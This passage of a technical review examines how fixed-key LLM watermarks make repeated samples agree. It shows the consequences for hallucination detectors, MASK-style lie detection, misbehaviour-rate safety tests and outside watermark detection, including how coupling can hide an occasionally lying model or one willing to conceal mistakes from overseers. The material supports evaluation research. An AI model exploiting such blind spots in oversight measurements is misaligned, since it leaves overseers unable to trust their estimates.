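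| Ministral 3 8B | 86.7 | 64.5 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 59.4 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.4 | 56.5 | 70.5 | 84.7 | 54.3 | 69.2 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 85.3 | 67.4 | 82.1 | 87.3 | 61.9 | 80.3 |

The AUROC fell by an average of 27.8 points with one fixed key and 9.2 points with the research implementation of SynthID-Text. The two Ministral models lost the least under the fixed key, and they also returned ten identical responses less often than the other three models (39–57% of requests, compared with 82–91%). Separate keys and shared context histories changed the AUROC by at most 1.4 points, and none of the differences was significant, so coupling is again the cause of the loss.

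Coupling again does less harm in mathematics, because responses diverge in their reasoning. On GSM8K, vLLM's watermark lowered the vote share's AUROC by 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B (from 89% to 82%), and by 15 points with JSON. On the harder MATH-500 problems with JSON, a fixed key lowered AUROC by 0.2 to 3.9 points across the five models.

These small losses can be misleading, however, because AUROC measures only whether doubtful questions rank below firm ones. On the same MATH-500 problems, the fixed key removed 10–32% of the natural disagreement between answers. Someone who chose a cut-off of eight votes before the provider turned on the watermark would therefore accept more doubtful answers afterwards, even if the ranking barely changed.

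The one exception to the pattern of false confidence was SynthID-Text on plain GSM8K problems, where it raised disagreement by 14% for the smaller Ministral model and 10% for the larger one. The same anomaly appeared in the majority-voting results. The vote share's AUROC did not fall for either model.

### How much there was to lose

Even without a watermark, disagreement is an imperfect guide to error. In the original tests of semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues combined five sets of questions with six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79%, compared with 69% for entropy over exact wordings, 70% for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 69% for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) still called semantic entropy state of the art, and aimed to reduce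 the computation it requires.

Semantic entropy works much less well when a model is confidently wrong. On the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an average entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, with five responses per question. The AUROC was only 58%, compared with 77–92% for classifiers that use the model's internal activations. Responses to questions like these contain little useful disagreement for a watermark to remove.

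*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes cases where a model writes the same faulty program every time, so its semantic entropy is zero. It proposes comparing programs from different models, which often make different mistakes. Coupling could weaken this remedy. If two models from one provider share a vocabulary and a key, they get the same keyed numbers for the same context and will agree more often than independent draws would. Comparing models from different providers avoids this problem because their keys differ.

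### Signs of doubt in a single response

Someone who can see the model's probabilities may not need a second response. In the bridge example, the model gives the year 1889 a probability of 30% whether the draw uses a key or true randomness. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that token probabilities could in principle reveal doubt even when every response gives the same wrong answer.

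A distortion-free watermark doesn't bias an uncertainty score that averages −ln p over responses, where p is the model's probability of each response. Averaged over watermark keys, a single response has its original distribution, so the expected score still equals the entropy of the model's distribution over responses. Ten identical responses provide only one draw for this average, but they don't bias it towards zero.

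*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) takes this approach, using a score that combines the average and highest token entropy in one response. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several responses. A provider with a fixed key could offer a score like this with each answer.

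*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) offers an apparent counterexample, in which token probabilities seem to miss doubt that only repeated sampling can reveal. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which suggests complete certainty. Yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, with a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The two figures can't describe the same distribution. If "D" had a probability above 99.9%, the chance of getting three other letters in five samples would be below one in 100 million. The samples probably came from a higher temperature or some other change in the settings.

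A more general weakness is that token probabilities mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may give one date a high probability while spreading probability across several ways to phrase the sentence, which is why Farquhar and colleagues grouped answers by meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids this problem by using linear probes to estimate uncertainty over meanings from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The probes don't need several responses, but they need access to the hidden states. If the entropies used to train a probe were measured under a shared key, they would be too low.

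Users can also ask the model to state its confidence. In tests of reasoning models, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence and agreement between answers worked best together. With the most samples, combining them gave an AUROC 2 to 5 points higher than the better of the two alone. A shared key affects both measures. If the same phrase comes before the confidence figure in every response, the keyed numbers used to choose that figure are also the same, so ten matching figures may all come from one random draw.

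### Checking a response against other responses

Many users can see only a model's text, not its probabilities or hidden states. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) offers these users a method that turns the consistency check described earlier, which relies on made-up details varying between responses, into a score.

The user first gets a main response at temperature 0, then samples 20 more at temperature 1. In one version, a language model judges whether each sample supports a given sentence of the main response. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. The sentence's final score is the average,

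(x₁ + ... + x_N)/N,

where x_n is the score from sample n. A score near 1 suggests that the model made the statement up. Manakul and colleagues built a test set of 238 biographies written by GPT-3. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences.

With a shared key, the 20 samples may all match each other but still differ from the main response. The main response is generated at temperature 0, where the key has no effect, while the samples are generated at temperature 1 and depend on the keyed numbers. If the samples all match, comparing the main response with 20 of them provides no more information than comparing it with one.

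Suppose the main response contains a made-up birth year that the model gives 40% of the time. About 12 of the 20 independent samples will contradict it, for a score near 0.6. If coupling makes the samples identical, the score is 0 for 40% of keys and 1 for the rest. For a true statement that the model gives 90% of the time, the independent score is near 0.1, while the coupled score is 0 for 90% of keys and 1 for the rest. Independent samples nearly always give the false statement the higher score, but coupled samples rank the two correctly 75% of the time, counting ties as half and assuming that the two statements use unrelated keyed numbers.

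That is a large loss, but the method still keeps as much information as one sample provides, whereas the vote share of ten identical answers provides none. This works only because the main response is generated at a different temperature from the samples. If the main response also comes from the same keyed sampler at temperature 1, all the samples repeat it and every sentence looks well supported.

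The GPT-3 biographies averaged 185 tokens, and texts of that length would often diverge from one another. Texts that shared a phrase such as "She was born in" would still have the same keyed numbers just before the year. Guo and colleagues did not test SelfCheckGPT, so its loss under a real watermark could differ from these calculations.

Running two detectors on the same responses doesn't protect against coupling. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) computes semantic entropy and a version of SelfCheckGPT from the same 25 responses to each prompt. For semantic entropy, it groups the responses by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither. If all 25 contradict the claim, they form one group, so the entropy is zero and doesn't flag the claim, while SelfCheckGPT gives it the worst score. If all 25 support the claim, both detectors pass it. A shared watermark key makes both kinds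 of unanimity more common, and in either case the 25 responses may amount to a single draw.

### Repeated questions as a test for lies

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so a test for lies needs a way to measure belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) infer a model's beliefs from how consistent its answers are. Each of their 1,500 examples includes a neutral question about a fact and a prompt that pressures the model to say something false about it, such as a request for a misleading press statement.

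They ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two questions about related details. They count a statement under pressure as a lie only if the answers agree with each other and the statement contradicts them. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

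Guo and colleagues measured uncertainty estimates but did not test lie detectors, so the effect of coupling on lie detection is inferred from how the detectors work.

A lie detection test that identifies a model's beliefs by asking the same question three times needs the answers to be independent. If a model gives three possible figures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, three independent answers all match only 16% of the time, so the test usually records no belief. Answers drawn with the same keyed numbers always match, so the test records a guess as a belief. If the model then gives a different figure under pressure, the test wrongly counts that as a lie.

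Ren and colleagues also found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, and took this as evidence of more coherent beliefs. A shared key could produce the same rise without any change in the model. This would affect only scenarios that include belief questions. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of MASK's six categories supplies the facts in the prompt and asks no such questions. At temperature 0, repeated answers match with or without a watermark, so the three repetitions add little.

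### Related and reworded questions

A tester who asks different questions instead of repeating one may still get the same keyed numbers with samplers such as vLLM's. If every answer starts with "yes" or "no", the shared key sets one random cut-off for all the questions, as in the earlier example of refusals, and the model answers "yes" whenever its probability of "yes" is above that cut-off.

Suppose the model gives a statement a 60% chance of being true. The tester asks whether it is true, then either rephrases the question or asks whether the opposite is true. The table shows how often the two answers conflict, assuming the model's probabilities are coherent.

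| Second question | Independent draws | Shared key |
|---|---|---|
| The same statement in other words | 48% | 0% |
| The opposite statement | 48% | 80% |

The watermark key acts on words regardless of their meaning, so a reworded question tends to get the same word again, which hides the model's doubt. When the model is asked about the opposite statement, repeating that word contradicts the first answer, which exaggerates the doubt. If the model gives a statement a 95% probability, sharing the key raises the rate of such contradictions only from 9.5% to 10%, so the problem mainly affects uncertain beliefs.

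Tests of logical consistency depend less on independent draws, because they compare answers to different inputs and don't need repeated answers to the same input to vary. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) propose checking whether a model's answers break consistency rules when nobody can verify the answers themselves. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record.

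Shared keyed numbers can even make such a test more accurate. Suppose a judge model grants bail with a probability of 60%, and 50% after someone adds a felony, which is a sensible order. With independent draws, the model still refuses bail without the felony and grants it with the felony 20% of the time, by chance. With a shared cut-off this never happens, because any cut-off low enough for bail at 50% is also low enough at 60%. Statisticians use common random numbers in this way to compare two simulated systems.

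However, a shared key also makes a real but small inconsistency appear less often. If the probabilities were reversed, bail would appear only after the felony 30% of the time with independent draws, but for 10% of keys with a shared key.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looks for lies by asking questions unrelated to the suspected lie. The test relies on the pattern of answers across many questions, so in principle it needs only one answer to each. But a shared cut-off can distort that pattern. If a model has a 50% chance of answering "yes" to each of twenty questions, independent draws give between 6 and 14 yeses about 96% of the time, while a shared cut-off gives either twenty or none. A detector tuned on unwatermarked answers could mistake that result for a sign of lying, or miss a real sign hidden by the watermark.

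MASK also includes a check that needs only one reply, so it doesn't rely on several replies being independent. After GPT-4o responded under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it whether that response had been truthful, and worded the question to release it from any role it had been playing. Its replies matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases. A watermark key can still influence the reply when the model is undecided.

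### Steady and occasional liars

A model that tells the same lie every time passes consistency tests even without a watermark. If it gives one false answer 99% of the time, ten independent responses all agree about 90% of the time. Two responses disagree only about 2% of the time, so there is very little disagreement for coupling to remove. If the model also gives the false answer to neutral questions, MASK records that answer as the model's belief and treats the lie as an honest mistake. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that semantic entropy does not detect systematic deception.

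Coupling does the most harm when a model lies only some of the time. Suppose a model answers a neutral question truthfully 70% of the time and falsely 30% of the time. Ten independent responses will include both answers 97% of the time, so the overseer can see that something is wrong without knowing which answer is true. If coupling makes the ten responses identical, the overseer sees only one of the answers. For seven keys in ten, the model appears to always tell the truth, and for the other three it appears to sincerely believe something false.

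## Measuring how often a model misbehaves, and what outside testers can do

Safety testers often want to know how many times in a thousand a model agrees to something it should refuse. They usually send a thousand different prompts and collect one response to each. A watermark key that makes repeated answers agree can also spoil this test, even though no prompt is repeated, if all the responses reach the decision through the same words.

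### One threshold for the whole test

Suppose each prompt describes a different situation at work and asks the model whether it would hide a mistake from its manager. Every response consists of "My final decision is" and then "yes" or "no", and each word is one token. As in the earlier example of refusals, the key then sets one threshold for all thousand prompts. In the additive form of the Gumbel-max rule, the model says "yes" when

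ln(p/(1 − p)) > g_no − g_yes,

where p is its probability of "yes" and the two g's are the keyed noise. The left side is the log-odds of "yes", and the right side is the threshold. The threshold follows a logistic distribution over keys, so it lies below the log-odds with probability exactly p.

If the model has a 30% chance of "yes" on every prompt, its log-odds are always −0.85. For 30% of keys, the threshold is below −0.85 and the tester measures a rate of 100%, while for the other 70% the tester measures 0%. The average over keys is correct, but the provider has only one key. A tester who sees no "yes" in a thousand responses would normally conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.3%, but here it is 30%.

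Testers who repeat the test a month later get the same result and may mistake it for confirmation. If the provider changes its key, the measured rate may jump from 0% to 100% even though the model hasn't changed.

This result is derived, not measured. It assumes a Gumbel-max sampler with one fixed key, two possible one-token answers, a context that has not appeared earlier in the response, and the same answer probabilities on every prompt. Guo and colleagues measured coupling only between responses to the same prompt, but they report that unmarked responses written to one template share its keyed contexts, so their detection scores shift together under a fixed key.

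Other samplers can have the same problem. In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka compares Claude's watermark to a random seed computed from a secret key and the four previous words, so the same word comes out every time. A tournament like SynthID-Text's leaves a little more to chance, but by the formula for one round, 30 rounds would give the measured rate in this example a standard deviation of at least about 40 points across keys, compared with 46 for Gumbel-max.

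### Varied prompts and long answers

When prompts differ in how strongly they tempt the model, the key sets a cut-off on p, and the measured rate is the share of prompts whose p is above it. The table shows four invented tests, each with a thousand prompts and a true average rate of 30%. Without a watermark, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of at most 1.4 percentage points in each test.

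| Chance of "yes" on each prompt | Standard deviation across keys, in points | Keys that give a measured rate of 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every prompt | 46 | 70% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 60% | 33 | 40% |
| 5% on half the prompts, 55% on the rest | 29 | 45% |
| 93% on three prompts in ten, 3% on the rest | 14 | 7% |

The error is small when one outcome is nearly certain for each prompt, because few keys have a cut-off extreme enough to change it. The error is large when the outcomes are about equally likely.

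Long answers usually weaken the effect, because the reasoning has often determined the decision before the closing phrase. The reasoning mostly has different contexts in different responses, because the prompts cover different subjects. Misbehaviour in a long task may also depend on many small choices rather than on one word.

But even weak coupling can matter in a big test, because the variance factor 1 + (K − 1)ρκ grows with the number of responses, K. If ρκ between responses to different prompts is 0.01, a thousand responses give an estimate about as precise as 91 independent ones would. At 0.05, the equivalent is about 20.

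### Changing the prompt

A tester who can't change the sampler can still change the prompts, most easily by adding a random string to each one. In the example, this does little because the string never enters the keyed context, so it can only slightly shift the model's probabilities. If the strings varied the chance of "yes" between 25% and 35%, nine keys in ten would still give a measured rate of exactly 0% or 100%.

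The table shows how far random strings restored the AUROC of the vote share in Guo and colleagues' tests on repeated responses from Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is for the vLLM setting that skips contexts overlapping the prompt, which makes the opening of responses truly random.

| Task and format | No watermark | vLLM default | Random string in prompt | Prompt contexts skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
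| TriviaQA, short answer | 83% | 50% | 62% | 83% |
| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 87% | 52% | 68% | 78% |
| TriviaQA, JSON | 85% | 50% | 69% | 52% |
| GSM8K | 89% | 82% | 87% | 87% |
| GSM8K, JSON | 91% | 76% | 84% | 85% |

On TriviaQA, the random string recovered between a third and just over half of the loss. It barely helped majority voting. With JSON answers to TriviaQA, the majority was right 54.1% of the time, no more often than without the string. With Ministral-3-8B, the string brought the AUROC for short answers to only 59%, compared with 87% without a watermark.

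Skipping prompt contexts had much the same effect on Ministral-3-8B, with an AUROC of 86% for short answers and 61% for JSON. The server's operator chooses this setting, but a tester might be able to exploit it by including the closing phrase in the prompt. The setting skips any context that occurs in the prompt, so the decision after that phrase should be unmarked. The phrase has to match token for token, and spaces and punctuation can change how it divides into tokens.

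### Changing the words just before the decision

A random string works much better if the model copies it into the response. Suppose each prompt contains a different code of at least four tokens, and the model has to write the code and then "yes" or "no". The code fills the keyed context, so each response gets its own threshold. Over a thousand prompts, the measured rate then has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points around 30%, the same as without a watermark.

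This follows from how the keyed numbers depend on the context, but Guo and colleagues did not test it. It should work for any sampler that uses only the last few tokens, including SynthID-Text. The code must come right before the decision, because four fixed tokens in between would restore the shared context. In JSON, that may mean putting the code inside the name of the answer field.

However, a strange code may change the behaviour that the tester wants to measure. Models also do not always follow such instructions. In an experiment described below, models that had to repeat an unusual string before answering more often failed to follow the instructions.

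Using several ordinary closing phrases is less intrusive. Ten phrases give ten thresholds, which reduces the standard deviation in the example from 46 points to about 15. The tester can also compare results between phrases. If the model says "yes" every time after "My final decision is" and never after "My final answer is", the watermark key is probably determining the answers.

When the model's decision is a single token, a tester who can see the model's probabilities can read the probability of misbehavior, such as 30%, from one call per prompt without sampling, whether or not there is a watermark. When the model reasons first, that probability depends on which reasoning was sampled, so the tester still needs several independent responses.

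### Asking for unmarked text

The cleanest solution is to turn the watermark off for the test. vLLM's opt-out allows this, but Claude has no opt-out. Changing the sampling settings on an older Claude model may make its watermark unreliable, but this is a poor substitute because the tester can't tell which responses are unmarked, and the new settings change the model's probabilities.

A provider worried that people would use an opt-out to avoid detection could restrict unmarked access to approved testers, much as Anthropic already restricts access to its watermark detector. The detector is of limited help here. It can confirm that a long response carries a mark, but a one-word decision contains too little text, and a mark doesn't prove that responses are coupled.

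Tests without the watermark measure the model's own tendencies, which can differ from what users of a watermarked service experience. Suppose a company's product always puts "My final decision is" just before the answer. Without the watermark, the model answers "yes" 30% of the time, but under the provider's key the product may answer "yes" every time or never. The company should also test its exact template with the watermark on, though the result will apply only to the current key and template.

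### One request or many

Some remedies make responses independent only within a single request, so they don't ensure independence across a thousand different prompts, each of which is a separate request. The table shows results for several samplers on the original example, in which the model has a 30% chance of answering "yes" to each prompt and each response consists only of the fixed phrase and the decision.

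| Sampler | Standard deviation of the measured rate, in points |
|---|---|
| No watermark | 1.4 |
| One fixed key | 46 |
| Two keys, mixed evenly at each token | 32 |
| A random key for each response, from a pool of ten | 15 |
| SOLO, one response per prompt | 46 |
| SOLO, ten responses per prompt | 4.6 |

Because SOLO clears its list of used contexts after each request, it gives no protection to a tester who requests one response per prompt. If the tester requests ten per prompt, only one of them uses the key at the decision. A tester on a server that uses SOLO should therefore request several responses at a time, even when one would normally be enough.

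### Noticing coupling from outside

Testers may not know which sampler a provider uses. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) designed statistical tests to detect watermarks using only prompts and replies.

One test looks for samplers that start at a random place in a fixed list of numbers. The tester asks for a continuation of "This is the story of" a thousand times, keeps 50 tokens of each reply, and counts the different texts. An unmarked model almost never repeats itself at that length. With a list of L entries, the same starting point always gives the same text, so n replies contain on average

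L(1 − (1 − 1/L)^n)

different ones. A thousand replies should contain about 251 different texts for a list of 256 entries, and about 791 for a list of 2,048. Gloaguen and colleagues detected both lists in all the models they tried, and could estimate the length of the list from the same replies.

A fixed-key Gumbel-max sampler that takes its contexts only from the response behaves like a list with a single entry, at least until a context repeats. Ten stories are enough to detect it, as long as the temperature isn't zero. But ten different stories don't prove independence, because a random opening makes stories diverge and a template later in the response can still couple the decisions.

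For samplers that depend on the last few tokens, another test fills the keyed context with a fixed string, as Water-Probe does. The tester gives the model a sentence opening such as "I bought", followed by one digit repeated several times, and asks it to complete the sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The tester collects 100 answers for each combination of opening and digit. If the model is watermarked, the fruit it picks most often changes with the digit in the same way for every opening. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the results many times and counts how often the shuffled results show a pattern at least as consistent.

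Gloaguen and colleagues designed this test for red-green lists, but it also detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B, with a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. For SynthID-Text, the digits had to match the context length exactly, so a tester would first have to estimate that length.

A sampler that keeps a history of used contexts needs a different test, because repeating a context turns the watermark off. The tester finds two fruits that the model picks about equally often and asks it to repeat an unusual string before choosing. After the first reply, the contexts in the string are in the history, so the next 75 replies follow the model's true probabilities. The tester then collects 75 more, clearing the history before each one by waiting or switching accounts. If the proportions of the two fruits differ between the two sets, the sampler has a history. One sampler that always makes the same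 choice for given keyed numbers produced p-values as low as 10^(−32).

If the history lasts for only one request, the tester doesn't need to wait. Many responses from a single request will vary, while single responses from separate requests will all match. The tester can also compare the two to learn whether it is safe to spread a test over many requests.

In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues ran all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro through their APIs. They found no sign of a watermark, and the lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135. After Google introduced SynthID-Text in the Gemini app and website, they also tested the API for Gemini 1.5 Flash and again found nothing, which agreed with Google's account of where it used the watermark. These results don't show whether current models are watermarked, since Claude's watermark came about two years later. The tests are cheap to repeat,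 costing about $2.43, $0.28 and $0.10 at OpenAI's November 2024 prices for GPT-4o.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because Gloaguen and colleagues can't guarantee that their tests will find every watermark. Turning the mark off for every second query didn't hide it from most of the tests. But with a list of 2,048 entries, using true randomness for 5% of the tokens defeated the story test. The researchers also built a Gumbel-max sampler that marks a token only if the preceding tokens were unpredictable enough. Raising that requirement weakened the outside test faster than it weakened the provider's own detector. Such a sampler would leave a decision after a fixed phrase unmarked, which makes this watermark less harmful as well as harder to find.

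### When shared randomness helps

Testers comparing two models sometimes want both to use the same random numbers, as Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) propose in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. If the models are identical, independent draws will make one look better by luck on some questions. With the same random seed, both give the same answers, so the tester sees at once that they don't differ.

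Let A and B be the two models' scores on a question. The variance of A − B with independent draws equals its variance with shared draws plus twice the covariance that sharing creates, so sharing draws helps whenever the models tend to succeed on the same ones. Suppose one model says "yes" 30% of the time and the other 40%. With independent draws, the variance of the difference is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. With shared Gumbel noise, the first model says "yes" only when the second does too, so they differ only 10% of the time and the variance is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. The tester therefore needs one fifth as many prompts for the same precision.

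Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. On the college computer science questions, comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples for the same error. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models, such as a model and its compressed version. There was no reduction for very different models, because their scores were not correlated. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) traces the method to common random numbers. It also describes later work that reduces grading by reusing scores where two systems' outputs match.

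Shared draws can change a ranking based on which of two answers a judge prefers, though they don't bias the difference between average scores. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two questions. A model wins a comparison if it gives the good answer and its opponent doesn't.

| Model | Good answer, question 1 | Good answer, question 2 | Win rate, independent draws | Win rate, shared draws |
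|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Second | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Third | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

The first model gives the most good answers on average, but it ranks last when the draws are independent. Shared draws rank it first, which is more sensible here. In a real comparison on 500 chat questions with GPT-4o as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first with its 8-bit version when the draws were independent, but came first alone when they were shared.

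A provider's fixed key is still not a good tool for comparing models, because it gives the same threshold after the same phrase every time. Corvelo Benz and colleagues used ten different seeds for each question. In the example with rates of 30% and 40%, two models that share a key and a vocabulary would show no difference for 90% of keys and a difference of 100 percentage points for the other 10%. If the models have different keys, the one with the lower true rate would look worse for 18% of key pairs.

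Having the models copy a new code into their responses for each prompt could supply the missing variety, because each new code gives new keyed numbers. Two models from one provider that share a key and a vocabulary get the same numbers if both write the same code just before the decision. In principle, an outside tester could then compare the models with common random numbers without seeing their probabilities, whereas the method of Corvelo Benz and colleagues requires access to those probabilities.

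## What each remedy costs in detection

A provider choosing a remedy must weigh what it repairs in repeated sampling against how many watermarked texts the detector will miss. Guo and colleagues measured both for nine samplers on the same 26 combinations of model, task and answer format, with ten responses per request.

### Repeated sampling and detection side by side

To pass their test for repeated sampling, a watermark must keep the accuracy of the majority answer within 1.5 points of its level without a watermark. The AUROC of the vote share must also not clearly fall, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the change must include zero or lie wholly above −2 points.

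The table shows how many combinations each sampler passed and its detection rate on unedited text. The averages weight all 26 combinations equally.

| Sampler | Passed, of 26 | Average detection rate | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed key | 1 | 51% | 51.6% |
| One key, truly random opening | 4 | 51% | 51.4% |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.3 | 11 | 52% | 52.8% |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.5 | 11 | 53% | 53.5% |
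| SynthID-Text | 1 | 42% | 42.1% |
| Random key from a pool of 16 | 16 | 36% | 29.1% |
| Ten separate keys | 23 | 38% | 33.1% |
| Context history, four-token contexts | 24 | 37% | 28.6% |
| SOLO | 26 | 42% | 37.1% |

Full independence therefore lowers detection by about 9 points with SOLO and 13 with ten keys. GumbelSoft does not lower detection, but at τ = 0.5 it passed only on GSM8K and on MATH-500 in the plain format. It failed every TriviaQA test.

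The last three samplers all make responses provably independent, so the few failures of the ten-key and context-history samplers must be due to chance. SOLO's perfect score doesn't make it more independent than they are. The rule is also lenient, because a noisy measurement has a wide confidence interval, which can include zero even when the loss is real.

### Why the order changes

The next table averages the detection rates over the five models.

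| Task and format | One key | Ten keys | Four-token history | SOLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52% | 36% | 35% | 42% |
| GSM8K, JSON | 46% | 32% | 29% | 36% |
| MATH-500, JSON | 80% | 69% | 68% | 72% |
| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 38% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| TriviaQA, JSON | 43% | 28% | 30% | 32% |

Using ten keys raises the detector's threshold by the same amount everywhere. Long solutions to MATH-500 problems often still clear the higher threshold, so detection falls by the smallest share there. Using a history reduces detection most where responses repeat each other's wording. In four of the ten GSM8K combinations, the detector caught significantly fewer responses with the four-token history than with ten keys, by 2.5 to 6.0 points.

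The model and the response format can affect detection more than the choice of remedy. With one fixed key, the detector recognised 13% of the TriviaQA responses that Qwen2.5-14B wrote with reasoning, but 63% of Ministral-3-8B's. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, asking for JSON raised the detection rate from 34.5% to 83.4%, perhaps because the model's wording was less predictable in that format.

Response length affects the detection rates more than it affects how the remedies rank. When Guo and colleagues scored only the first 64 tokens of GSM8K responses, SOLO detected 23.6% and ten keys detected 16.7%. SOLO stayed ahead on average at every length they tried.

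A history lowers detection more when a user requests more responses. If the user requests only one, no other response can use up its contexts, so the history doesn't reduce detection. On the JSON solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, SOLO's contexts gave a detection rate of 55.7% with the history off, which is equivalent to requesting a single response. With the history on, the rate was 44.8% for four responses and 37.1% for ten.

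With a pool of ten keys, by contrast, the detector has to test all ten on every text, including texts from people who asked for one response. It detects only about a third of these single-response texts on this task. Most people read one response at a time, so a comparison based on requests for ten responses overstates how much histories would reduce detection in ordinary use. A provider could improve detection with a pool by using one key for all single-response requests and allotting that key most of the allowed false positives, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

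### After editing

SOLO's lead shrinks when someone edits the text. The table shows its lead in percentage points, averaged across the 26 combinations, with thresholds reset for each kind of edit.

| Edit | Lead over ten keys | Lead over four-token history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| 5% deleted and 5% inserted | 3.2 | 1.1 |

SOLO marks more positions than the simpler four-token history, but replacing words removes its lead because it loses a larger share of them. The detector recovers a keyed number only if the token and its whole context survive. With 10% of tokens replaced, a token and the four before it all survive with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. For SOLO, the token and the two before it survive 73% of the time, but each anchor also has about a 17% chance of changing, which leaves 50%.

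Heavier edits make the watermark hard to detect with any of these methods. After 20% insertions and deletions, the average detection rate was 14.9% for SOLO and 12.2% for ten keys.

Paraphrasing reduces detection even more. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* tested detection on texts of about 500 tokens paraphrased by DIPPER, a program that rewrites text while keeping its meaning. No distortion-free method had a detection rate above 5.1%. Unigram, a red-green list that ignores the context, still reached 59% at its strongest setting, but it distorts every response. Once text has been paraphrased, the choice among remedies for coupling hardly affects detection.

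### How fair the comparison is

Guo and colleagues scored SynthID-Text with a plain average, although its developers recommend a weighted average or a trained detector, so its 42% is a lower limit. SynthID-Text passed only one combination under repeated sampling, and a better detector would not change that result.

The key pools were tested only with four-token contexts, not with SOLO's. On the JSON solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, switching from four-token contexts to SOLO's raised the detection rate of a single shared key from 51.6% to 55.7%. That gain is as large as SOLO's lead over a pool of ten keys on the same task, so a pool that used SOLO's contexts might match SOLO's detection rate.

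Guo and colleagues also designed SOLO, so a replication by another group would be stronger evidence. SOLO's advantage over the nearest rival is smaller than the comparison with ten keys suggests. On unedited text, SOLO significantly beat the best other watermark that passed for the same model in 17 combinations, or 13 after correcting for 26 comparisons. After replacements, it won in one combination and lost in two.

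### False accusations under one key

To compare samplers fairly, Guo and colleagues set each threshold using thousands of unmarked responses to the same task. The standard formula would have been unsuitable because it gives the right false positive rate only on average over keys. On GSM8K responses from Qwen2.5-7B, a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts flagged between 0.28% and 6.68%, depending on the key, the sampler and the format. At the highest rate, about 60 of 900 unmarked texts would be wrongly flagged instead of 9.

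The templates that couple responses also cause this error. Suppose many unmarked texts of 100 tokens contain the same phrase of 20 tokens and otherwise have nothing in common. The detector gives the phrase the same score in all of them. Over many keys, that score averages 20, and the threshold for the whole text is about 125. The false positive rate for these texts then depends on how the phrase scores under the provider's one key:

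| Score of the shared phrase | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.5% |
| 25 | 1.9% |
| 30 | 5.6% |

About one key in 45 gives the phrase a score above 30. With such a key, everyone who fills in the same form or follows the same outline faces the higher risk, and rerunning the test gives the same result.

Independent responses do not prevent this, because the people at risk never used the sampler. Across all tasks for three models, the highest rate with SOLO's detector was 6.83% for any single key and 2.40% for the ten-key pool. The pool's rate was probably lower because lucky and unlucky keys partly offset one another.

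A stricter threshold flags less unmarked text but misses more marked text. On the JSON solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, SOLO's detection rate fell from 33.8% at a nominal false positive rate of 1% to 11.5% at 0.01%. On TriviaQA responses with reasoning from Qwen2.5-14B, the stricter threshold still flagged 0.08% of unmarked texts, eight times the nominal rate.

*Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem in human writing when it tested a watermark that carries a hidden message, using one key for all the texts in each setting. The false positive rate exceeded its theoretical upper limit in seven of eight settings. The problem can be much smaller with varied text. On a million Wikipedia passages, Sander and colleagues found false positive rates close to the intended ones, down to about 1 in 10,000.

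Setting thresholds from real text can keep each key's false positive rate below the nominal rate. *DenMark* (2026), a watermark for diffusion language models, uses separate thresholds for texts of different lengths. Over 100 keys, its average false positive rate was about 0.6% at a nominal 1%, and the worst key reached 0.98%. For templated text, though, the detector's operator would need unmarked examples of the same template, which a teacher or journalist with one suspicious document may not have.

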